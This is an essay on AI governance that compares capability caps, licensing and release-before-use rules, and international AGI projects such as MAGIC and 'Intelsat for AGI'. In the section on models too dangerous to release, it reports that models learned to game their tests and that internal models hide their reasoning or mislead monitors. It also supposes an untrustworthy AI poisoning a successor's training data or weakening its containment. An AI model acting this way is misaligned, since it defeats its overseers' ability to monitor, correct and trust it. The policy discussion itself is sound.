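The same square root limits how much a lead is worth. Suppose that the internal model makes each researcher 12 times as productive and that rivals, who have only the best public model, get a gain of 9 times. (Both labs are otherwise identical in this example, and the 9 is invented.) The leader then has a third more effective labour, and its algorithms improve about 15% faster:

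$$\sqrt{\frac{12}{9}} \approx 1.15.$$

If the leader advances by 29 points a year, its rivals fall behind by at most 4 points a year, and they could plausibly make that up by copying and hiring. If the public model gave the rivals only a threefold gain, the leader's algorithms would improve twice as fast as theirs. The rivals could then fall behind by as much as 14.5 points a year, which is much harder to make up.

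So a lot depends on how much more a researcher gets done with the internal model than with the best public one. A gap of nine weeks suggests the difference is small, while Sottiaux's account suggests it can be large. Compounding of any kind is also limited for now. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers did describe "signs of life".

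Most everyday questions, such as whether two medicines are safe together, don't involve competing against anyone. When the public model answers them correctly nearly every time, a private model with a five-point lead is right a percentage point or two more often. Even if the lead stays at five points, it becomes less useful as the public model improves, because more of these questions become easy for both models. A public floor without a cap looks sufficient for such questions, provided it reaches everyone.

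### The case for a floor alone

The best argument for doing without a cap is that leads disappear quickly. Liberty observes that AI techniques spread much faster than the know-how for making advanced chips. Researchers change jobs, and developers can train their models on the answers of a rival's public model. Anthropic's range of models may show how strong this effect is. The Opus models have recently gained about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models, a difference that dprkay attributes partly to Opus learning from Mythos.

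If several developers stay close in capability, none of them has the best model for long, and each has a reason to release its models before the others do. But this spreads power only among developers. Five companies that are all nine weeks ahead of the public could still use their lead against the public, for instance by lobbying against a law they all dislike.

Diminishing returns should also help the followers. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down first, while the others can still pick up discoveries already made. This is plausible in the long run but has not happened so far, since METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

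There may be diminishing returns in use as well as in research. Liberty argues that a slightly weaker model built deeply into a company's work can be worth more than a stronger one the company has not learned to use. A hospital that has spent a year fitting the public advisor into its routines might therefore do better than a rival with a newer model and no experience of it. Such experience helps much less against the developers, which are probably the world's most practised users of AI.

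Broad access also strengthens defence. Software makers know their own systems and have the right to change them, and attackers have neither advantage. If thousands of software makers can search their code with a strong model, they can fix many flaws before anyone exploits them. This argument supports keeping the lag in access short. Defenders may well come out ahead if they get a model on the same day as attackers, but if they get it six months later, they will spend those months exposed to flaws they cannot find.

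### What each side needs to be true

A public floor alone keeps power dispersed only if the lag stays at weeks or a few months even as progress speeds up. At least two developers with opposing interests must also stay close enough to constrain each other, and a better internal model must not make its owner's researchers so productive that rivals can no longer catch up. Finally, nobody must be able to gain an irreversible advantage during the lag. A trader who makes a fortune in nine weeks can lose it again, and the state can tax or sue a company that becomes too strong. But a government that uses nine weeks to disable its rival's weapons, or to make itself impossible to remove, may never have to give up the advantage.

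The floor is sufficient only if all four of these conditions hold, which is a lot to require. But supporters of a cap have to show that failure is likely enough to justify holding everyone back. They also have to show that a cap would remove the private lead rather than move it to an exempt developer or to a country that ignores the law.

On current evidence, a floor alone probably works for ordinary advice and most business competition. It is much less likely to work for cyber conflict between states and the race to build the next model, where a lead of nine weeks may already matter and one of six months at today's pace would matter a great deal. This is a reason to control the gap, but a government could do that without a permanent cap, for example through the rules that Patel and Brinton propose.

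## Licences and release rules for private developers

The American licensing designs of June 2026 focus on model release. By November the debate had shifted to what developers may do with unreleased models.

### From application to penalty

A licence that enforced a capability ceiling would require a developer to register a training run in advance, let examiners test the unfinished model at intervals, and stop training if the model passed the ceiling. The 2026 designs include many of these requirements, but their purpose is to prevent catastrophes, not to keep developers from having more capable AI than the public.

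The law first has to define which developers must apply for a licence. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which accompanied the June essay by Amodei, covers models that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. The imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips would pass that threshold in 29 days, while Apertus falls a little below it. The framework applies only if the developer also earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This financial test exempts universities and small firms. It would probably also exempt a hedge fund that spent $900 million on a model for its own trades and sold no AI. The counterweight argument is about private users like this fund, so a ceiling would have to depend on the model alone.

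OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law eight days before Anthropic published its framework. Khan (2026) reviews each provision of the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. The blueprint's main duty applies to "the most capable frontier models", but Khan notes that it does not yet define the threshold for that category.

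The next choice is which act triggers the duty. OpenAI's blueprint requires a government evaluation before public release, and Anthropic's framework also centres on deployment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation that would apply much earlier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. A legal cap needs this earlier trigger because a company can use a forbidden model internally before it applies to release it.

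Proposals differ on who should then test the model. Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would run their own tests and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. OpenAI would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. Amodei's second principle allows testing by government agencies or by third parties those agencies license. Khan observes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could test every model itself without waiting for a private profession of assessors to appear. Government testing seems the better choice for a cap, because a company that pays its own examiner has an interest in a low score.

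The designs differ most over who can refuse permission to release a model. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that the duty would therefore be weakest when the agency was busiest, and notes that a draft House bill implies a budget of only about $100 million a year. Khan considers a time-limited extension a safer default than automatic permission.

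Anthropic's framework would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. Amodei's November principles extend that power to internal training and deployment, and would have the government use it through a defined administrative process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The halt on Fable 5 in June shows that the US government can already interrupt a release on national-security grounds. A licensing law would also let it stop a model that nobody outside the company has seen, and give the company a procedure for contesting the decision.

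Anthropic's framework sets civil penalties for breaches, based on a company's global annual revenue and higher for repeat offenders. OpenAI's blueprint calls for enforceable consequences and keeps developers liable for severe harms, but Khan finds this the least developed part of the plan. Damages are awarded only after the harm and cannot undo a catastrophe. A fine is also a weak way to enforce a capability cap, because the company can pay it and keep the model's weights. A regulator would need the power to make the company delete or seal the weights.

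### Safety conditions and capability limits

A regime can have every one of these powers and still place no limit on how capable a private model may be. Let $P$ again be the capability of a private model and $C$ the ceiling, and let $S$ stand for the strength of its safeguards. A capability limit allows a model only if

$$P \le C,$$

however safe it is. A safety condition allows a model of any capability if

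$$S \ge s(P),$$

where $s(P)$ is the standard that the regulator sets for models at that level. A developer with excellent safeguards could satisfy the second rule and be years ahead of everyone else.

| Design | Legal status | Who could stop a model | Models that stay private | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Voluntary review | Nobody | No duty | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Proposed law | Nobody | Periodic assessments | None, safety duties only |
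| Anthropic's framework, June | Proposed law | The government | Main focus is deployment | None, safety conditions only |
| Joint Commitment, October | Voluntary | Nobody | No duty | None |
| EU AI Act | Law | European Commission | Coverage in dispute | None, safety duties only |
| Amodei's principles, November | Proposed law | The government | Covered in training and use | Thresholds that rise with safety, and a wait |

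The two voluntary designs are the weakest candidates for a cap. Khan describes the White House's June executive order as focusing on "voluntary preclearance", in contrast to the mandatory evaluation OpenAI proposed. In October the White House and some leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. Self-regulation might improve safety even if one company stays out, but it could not keep private developers level with the public, because that company would have the best model. Amodei makes the same point about safety, and Stanton quotes the warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company".

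The EU AI Act is binding law, but it is unsettled whether it covers models that never go on sale. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market.

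Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that these gaps cover everything they keep in-house. The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted the warning. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. A model that attacks another company's servers clearly affects people outside its developer. A regulator could also argue that a model is essential to next year's commercial product if it writes the code and training data for it. The company would presumably answer that this is research. Even if the regulator won, the Act would require risk assessment, security and incident reports, and the Commission could order a model off the European market. A developer that managed the risks could still have a much better model than the public.

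Amodei's fifth principle is the closest of these designs to a ceiling. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises it as capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. The threshold would act as a ceiling for frontier companies until the safeguards caught up. But Amodei intends the threshold to move. The essay calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The principle also gives the public no right to a model at the permitted level.

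The third principle would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which may matter more for a future cap than the principle's modest wording suggests. Parekh compares these evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. METR's staff had narrower access during their assessment. An evaluator with an employee's access could see which model the researchers were using on a given day, and every rule on internal use depends on knowing that. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

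OpenAI and Amodei also disagree about state laws. OpenAI's blueprint would have federal law displace state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan worries that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI was ready to replace them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's view that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Under that approach, a state such as California could perhaps set a capability limit even if Congress did not. OpenAI's June position may be out of date. Mills reports that Sam Altman has since praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

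### A wait before building the next model

Under Amodei's fourth principle, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. AI already does routine jobs in AI development, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a limit somewhere between the two, and a waiting period sets one without a list of forbidden tasks.

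Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh reports that its staff may use a new model for safety and security work during that time, but not for research that would make future models more capable. The company also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

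Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. If a system that nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, and no progress happens during the waits, Anthropic's rule delays that system by $6 \times 14 = 84$ days.

Even Häggström's estimate of the delay seems too generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126 days. Häggström's arithmetic would give 360 days for the 60-day waits. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 60-day waits would provide only about a third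 of a year. The result comes from a single forecasting model, though the mechanism is hard to dispute.

A waiting period does even less to narrow the public-private gap. The developer has the model from the first day and may use it for anything except building a better one. It could use the model for trading or to plan a lobbying campaign for all 90 days, and then never release it.

### Rules that tie research to release

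Patel supports the 90-day wait but would start it only when the public gets the model. Brinton would have no waiting period and require only that the lab has already released the model. Brinton concedes that this rule alone would not slow AI enough, but values it because it is clear and would leave most of the labs' revenue intact.

Both are release-before-use rules. Let $B(t)$ be the capability of the developer's best public model on day $t$, and $R(t)$ that of the best model its researchers may use to develop AI. Brinton's rule amounts to

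$$R(t) \le B(t),$$

and Patel's to

$$R(t) \le B(t - 90).$$

Brinton's rule would give the public tools at least as good as those the lab's researchers have. Patel's rule would keep the researchers three months behind the public, a gap of about 7 points at the recent rate of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 4 January 2027, spends nine weeks (Anthropic's average lag) on filters and other preparations, and releases it on 8 March. The table shows how the differences affect the first day the developer could use the model to help build the next one.

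| Rule | Released on 8 March | Never released |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 January | 4 January |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 18 January | 18 January |
| Amodei's 60 days | 5 March | 5 March |
| Amodei's 90 days | 4 April | 4 April |
| Brinton's rule | 8 March | Never |
| Patel's rule | 6 June | Never |

For a developer that releases its models at the usual pace, Brinton's rule delays research use by about as long as Amodei's 60-day wait. Under Amodei's rule, a developer loses nothing by keeping a model private, but Brinton's and Patel's rules bar private models from use in AI research. Patel's rule is by far the strictest for released models, though the developer could shorten the delay by releasing sooner. If it released the model to the public on the day training ended, research use could begin on 4 April, as under Amodei's 90-day wait.

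Each of these rules would have delayed Anthropic's use of Mythos in capability research in 2026. Most Anthropic staff got an early version in late February. Amodei's wait, counted from then, would have ended between late April and late May. Brinton's rule would have kept Mythos out of capability research until the release of Fable 5 in June. Patel's would have kept it out until at least early September, so Anthropic's researchers would have worked through the spring and summer with older models.

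"At least" is necessary because Anthropic suspended public access to Fable 5 within days of releasing it. Neither Patel's one-sentence rule nor Brinton's settles whether the 90 days keep running during a suspension. If they do, a model that the public had for less than a week can qualify for research. If they stop, a government that cuts off public access also halts the lab's research on the next model. Stopping the count fits the purpose better because it prevents the lab from pulling ahead while everyone else has no access.

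### Models that are too dangerous to release

The main objection to these rules is that some models should never reach the public. Mills reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already believe this about models inside their own companies. Training by reward has taught models to game their tests. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors. Some insiders expect a technical solution, while others would rather stop training new models.

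Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous inside the lab. An untrustworthy AI that builds its successor could poison the training data or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain the new model. The successor would have all the current model's dangerous abilities and new ones. On this view, the problems a developer has to solve before release are therefore a subset of those it has to solve before letting the model do AI research. A company should not tell the public that a model is too unreliable for them and then use it to build the next one. Anthropic concedes a good part of this in its statement to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

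The reply is convincing about models that deceive their developers but weaker about misuse. A few hundred vetted researchers could write training code with an obedient model that knows how to make a dangerous virus, and there would be little risk because none of them is trying to make one. Among a billion users, somebody will be trying, and that person can reword the request thousands of times until one version gets through. The lab doesn't need a filter strong enough to stop that person when only its own staff use the model, so public release raises a problem that internal research does not. Patel argues that monitors that miss a user making a bioweapon would also miss rogue agents in a data centre, but the two tasks differ. Inside the lab, the company knows its users and can inspect every log, although a rogue AI may be far better at hiding than any human user.

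Patel's rule makes allowances for the misuse objection where it is strongest. It lets developers build filters before release, and it lets the public version refuse dangerous requests. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research once Fable, the version with safeguards, was out. The objection then applies only to models that remain too dangerous to release even with the best available filters. A lab could still study and test such a model, but could not use it to do AI research.

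Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up with development. Constantin adds that the pause will last until the filters that detect misuse improve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. However, its published 14-day wait for capability research still applies, so the company could use a new model to improve the next one two weeks after training it, even with no public release expected. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, pausing release would also have paused research use.

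That would give Anthropic a strong reason to fix its filters and an equally strong reason to declare them good enough. This is probably the most serious problem with tying research to release. Under Patel's rule, each extra week of safety testing before release delays the developer's use of its best research tool by a week, and a rival that tests less gets its tool sooner. If the wait started when training ended, developers would not have this reason to cut testing short. The remedy is to combine Patel's rule with Amodei's. A regulator that can block a release would decide when the model is safe enough, and the model could not help with AI research until it had passed and the public had had it for the required time.

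If the pessimists Mills interviewed are right and nobody finds a way to control stronger models, the combined rule would work almost like a cap, though no legislator would have chosen a number. No stronger model would pass, so researchers would be limited to the best model already in public hands, and their research tools would stop improving. They could still use that model to train new ones, and the company could still use the new models outside AI research.

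### Ways around a release rule

A developer could nominally satisfy Patel or Brinton by releasing a model that hardly anyone can use. It might charge a hundred times the running cost, limit each customer to ten questions a day, or accept only a few hundred applicants. Fable 5.2 would clearly count as a public release, but Mythos 5.2, which is available by application, would be a hard case. The law would have to define release by price, volume and eligibility, much as a floor does. One simple test is whether an ordinary customer can buy as much use as a lab researcher gets, at a price close to the cost of providing it.

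Weakened versions are harder to deal with, because some weakening, such as a refusal to design pathogens, is desirable. Patel also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to build their own next generation during the American waiting period. This would remove much of the rule's benefit, because the public could use the model for legal and medical questions but not for AI research, the competition most likely to produce a lasting lead. It would also block smaller American labs that depend on other companies' public models.

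A developer could also use the same name to release a version that reasons for less time or a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs. Examiners could check by running the original and the released model on secret test questions with equal token budgets. The law could treat a large difference in results as proof that the developer had not released the original, except in listed subjects such as biology and cyber attacks.

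Disputes over what counts as the same model would arise constantly, because developers save a copy every few hours during training, continue training old models on new tasks, and build better tools around unchanged weights. It would be excessive to require a separate release for a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which may have come from the same training run as a public one. But if every copy from an approved run counts as approved, a developer could release an early copy and then train for another six months.

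Amodei's wait has the same problem in another form, since it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If the regulator counts three points on Anthropic's index as significant, a developer that improves its research model by 29 points a year and updates it every month gains about 2.4 points each time and never has to wait. The regulator could close this loophole by comparing each new version with the last one that completed its wait, instead of with the version just before it. The second monthly update would then be nearly 5 points ahead and would trigger the rule. The regulator would also need to set the starting date carefully, because a company that may start the wait when the first stage of training ends can use the 60 days for further training it would have done anyway, and lose no time.

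Exemptions for safety work offer another way around the cap. A tool that finds errors in training data makes the next model both safer and more capable, and research on getting a model to follow instructions does the same. Somebody has to decide whether each project qualifies as safety work, and a lab in a hurry will tend to classify its projects that way. Embedded evaluators could review the larger projects, but they could hardly review every request a researcher sends to a model.

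Much of this trouble arises because the rules are narrow. Inspectors who must separate AI research from other work have to know the purpose of each use. A broader rule that forbade any internal use of an unreleased model except testing and approved safety work would be easier to check. The developer would keep the model on a separate cluster, and evaluators would control access to it. Anthropic already has restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Parekh. The broader rule would also cover the trader and the lobbyist, whom Patel's and Brinton's rules do not cover, and so come much closer to making premise 4 true. It would burden developers more, because they could no longer try out a new model on their own ordinary work before selling it.

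## A single international developer with exclusive rights

Licences and release rules let private companies work at the frontier but restrict what they may do there. Several proposals would instead have one international body build the strongest models, and some would bar everyone else from building models that capable. This would make a cap easier to enforce. No private lab could lawfully have a model above the cap, so inspectors would no longer have to work out what a lab's researchers were doing with an unreleased one. The international developer would still have such a model, however, and the governments that control the developer might too.

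### MAGIC's four features

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the purest of these designs, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in October 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

"Exclusive" means that no other institution in the world could use more than a set amount of compute to train a model. Most AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so member states would order those companies to refuse larger training runs. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before.

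A "safety-focused" consortium would start at roughly the level of GPT-4, rather than race to build the strongest model it could, and would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would move on to stronger models only after proving the current ones safe, and would stop if it could not. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far that such designs work.

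The security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The facility would have no connection to the internet, staff would know only their own part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from 1942 to 1946. The precedent is mixed because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and several other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

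"Collective" means that any country could join and share the benefits. Scientific results, such as successors to AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes), would probably come first and cost almost nothing to share. General-purpose systems would come later, if at all, and members would divide the profits.

The last two features conflict, since every new member could leak research. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let many countries join the ban but only a few join the research. Even member governments would see research only after vetting. For example, a leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might make the largest models much stronger. Nobody would have a right to put questions to MAGIC's best model. The consortium would decide what to give its members, and each government would decide what to pass on to its citizens.

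The proposal sets aside whether any of this is politically feasible and what laws the ban would need. It suggests only that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty.

### Intelsat for AGI

A January 2026 design, which Forethought attributes to the philosopher William MacAskill, is much more specific. MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

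The plan in Forethought's note has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

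Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a company train above the compute threshold if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* explains the reason for this exception. MacAskill thinks AI research is the most worrying ability because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He therefore argues that the project should monopolise only large training runs that aim at this ability or at other potentially catastrophic ones, such as engineering pathogens, and that governments should encourage private work on AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiation.

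This narrower monopoly would do little to make a public advisor the best advisor available. A hedge fund could lawfully own the best forecasting model in the world, as long as the model was poor at AI research. The ceiling would apply to competition to build the next model but not to trading, lawsuits or elections. It might also be hard to enforce because, as MacAskill acknowledges, outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with some further training.

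The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of the data centres would be in the United States. To stop the American government from taking over once the project had built AGI, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

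Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same plan, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. To apply it here, let $s$ be the key that unlocks the weights. A computer picks five random numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$ and forms

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5.$$

The first country receives the value $f(1)$, the second $f(2)$, and so on up to $f(9)$. Any six of these values determine the whole curve and therefore $s$. Five values reveal nothing about $s$, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in a suitable finite number system.

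This protects the weights while they are in storage. But the chips need the weights in usable form to answer questions, so a government that seized a running data centre might be able to copy them. The kill switches are meant for such a seizure. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept them and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, so the American chips would keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

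Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stayed below the threshold and did not attack members. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to whichever models the project chose to open, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it. One reason is that AI might speed up its own development less than once seemed likely. Another is that companies may have enough commercial reason to make their models safe.

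### Who can win a vote

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies could not vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. If all shares are voted, the United States has 52% of the vote and everyone else has 48%, so the United States can pass or block any of these decisions alone.

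Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include what values to give the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether a country is in good standing. The United States alone is 14.7 percentage points short of two thirds. The other eight founders have 15% of the votes, which brings the group to 67%, barely enough to pass a decision. If even one founder voted no, the others would probably need votes from outside the group.

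MacAskill's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight, and any four founders could block it, however few votes they had. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this condition, so the United States could pass a major decision with the votes of the countries that had bought shares, even if every other founder objected.

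The sale of shares to companies could weaken the allies further. Suppose that companies hold $n$ percent of the equity and that the project counts only shares with votes. The American share of the vote is then

$$\frac{52}{100-n},$$

which reaches two thirds when $n$ is 22. If companies bought nearly all of the 23% on sale, the United States could pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

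| Coalition | Votes if countries buy the 23% | Votes if companies buy the 23% |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| United States and five average founders | 61.4% | 79.7% |
| All nine founders | 67.0% | 87.0% |
| United States and countries that buy shares | 75.0% | no such countries |
| Everyone except the United States | 48.0% | 32.5% |

The same would be true on the project's first day, before it had sold any of those shares. If the reserved 10% carried no votes either, which is possible because some of it would go to countries outside the project, companies would need to buy only 12 points. This is presumably an oversight, since MacAskill writes of the United States having 52% of the votes. The treaty could fix the American share at that level or restore the founders' condition. Without one of these changes, the allies might have no formal check on the decisions they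 are most meant to influence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core of the idea as giving other countries a real say over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

The rules also make withholding a model easier than releasing it. Release needs two thirds of the votes, but members can keep a model private by doing nothing. The United States alone could block a release, and so could any four founders if their condition applied. The list of major decisions does not include member governments' use of an unreleased model, so the United States could approve that use alone unless members counted it as deployment.

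### Partnerships without a ban

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that would include neither the United States nor China. Its intended members are "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent but too few resources to stay at the frontier on their own. Such countries can do without American and Chinese AI and fall behind, or buy it and risk losing access, as happened to ENISA with Mythos in June.

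The bridge powers would pool chips, data and researchers. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The blueprint also projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group could afford more easily than a single country.

This partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers and would not have exclusive rights or ban anyone's models. Its founders would choose whether to license their models, offer access through a central service or publish the weights, so the public would not be guaranteed a minimum level of access either. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder to withhold technology than a single country would. That seems right about withholding it from each other, but it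 is less convincing about withholding it from their citizens, which all the governments might prefer to do.

Haydn Belfield's plan for an allied partnership, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is closer to a monopoly. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led while allies shared the cost. The partnership would train a pilot model and then larger ones, and would eventually absorb the private projects, though Belfield rules out "banning" private developers. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a time, and to other buyers later.

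The partnership could therefore become exclusive in practice, but not in law. A rich company could still build a large cluster from older chips and train on it for longer. Priority for new chips slows rivals down, whereas a legal cap would limit how capable their AI could be.

Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and consult its allies, who could complain or leave. The plan is more specific than the others about how people would use the model. Users in member countries could reach it over the internet, or a licensed company or public agency in each country could receive the weights and run a local service. Belfield ranks the allied project above private and national projects for legitimacy and safety, but below both for feasibility. Belfield also accepts that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power.

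| Design | Exclusive? | Who decides what to release | What the public is promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, by law | The consortium | Benefits through member states |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, though the project can approve exceptions | Two thirds of votes, perhaps with two thirds of founders | Restricted access, if the project opens a model |
| Oxford Martin blueprint | No | The founding members | Nothing fixed |
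| Belfield's partnership | Not by law, perhaps through chip sales | The United States, after consulting allies | Access in member countries |

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In January 1946 the US government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world could control nuclear energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee recommended a global authority that would run every part of the nuclear fuel cycle relevant to weapons and leave only peaceful uses to individual countries.

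Bernard Baruch presented a version of this arrangement, for atomic energy, to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* proposes an authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with the raw material. Baruch did not believe that safeguards alone could stop a country bent on aggression. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Evatt told the Australian government that Baruch demanded "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators.

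Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections at once, while the United States promised to give up its own bombs later. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* says the haggling lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, had much weaker powers and relied on partial measures.

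The same essay, published elsewhere as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International control of powerful technology* (2021) is more hopeful, finding that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. Such support was not enough for the 1946 plan to succeed, and ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes that failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

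The leading country would give up less under MacAskill's plan than under Baruch's, because the United States would keep most of the control. The United States is therefore more likely to agree, but China is less likely to, because it would have to stop frontier training now and rely on promises from a body it could never outvote. The Soviet Union refused similar terms in Baruch's plan.

### The original Intelsat

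Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent because it worked. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. It chose to share one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. Negotiations began after Congress passed a law in August 1962, and two years later the United States reached an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

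The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would always keep a majority. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 points from its partners. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

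Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier for groups of countries to set up separate systems. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of the business, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

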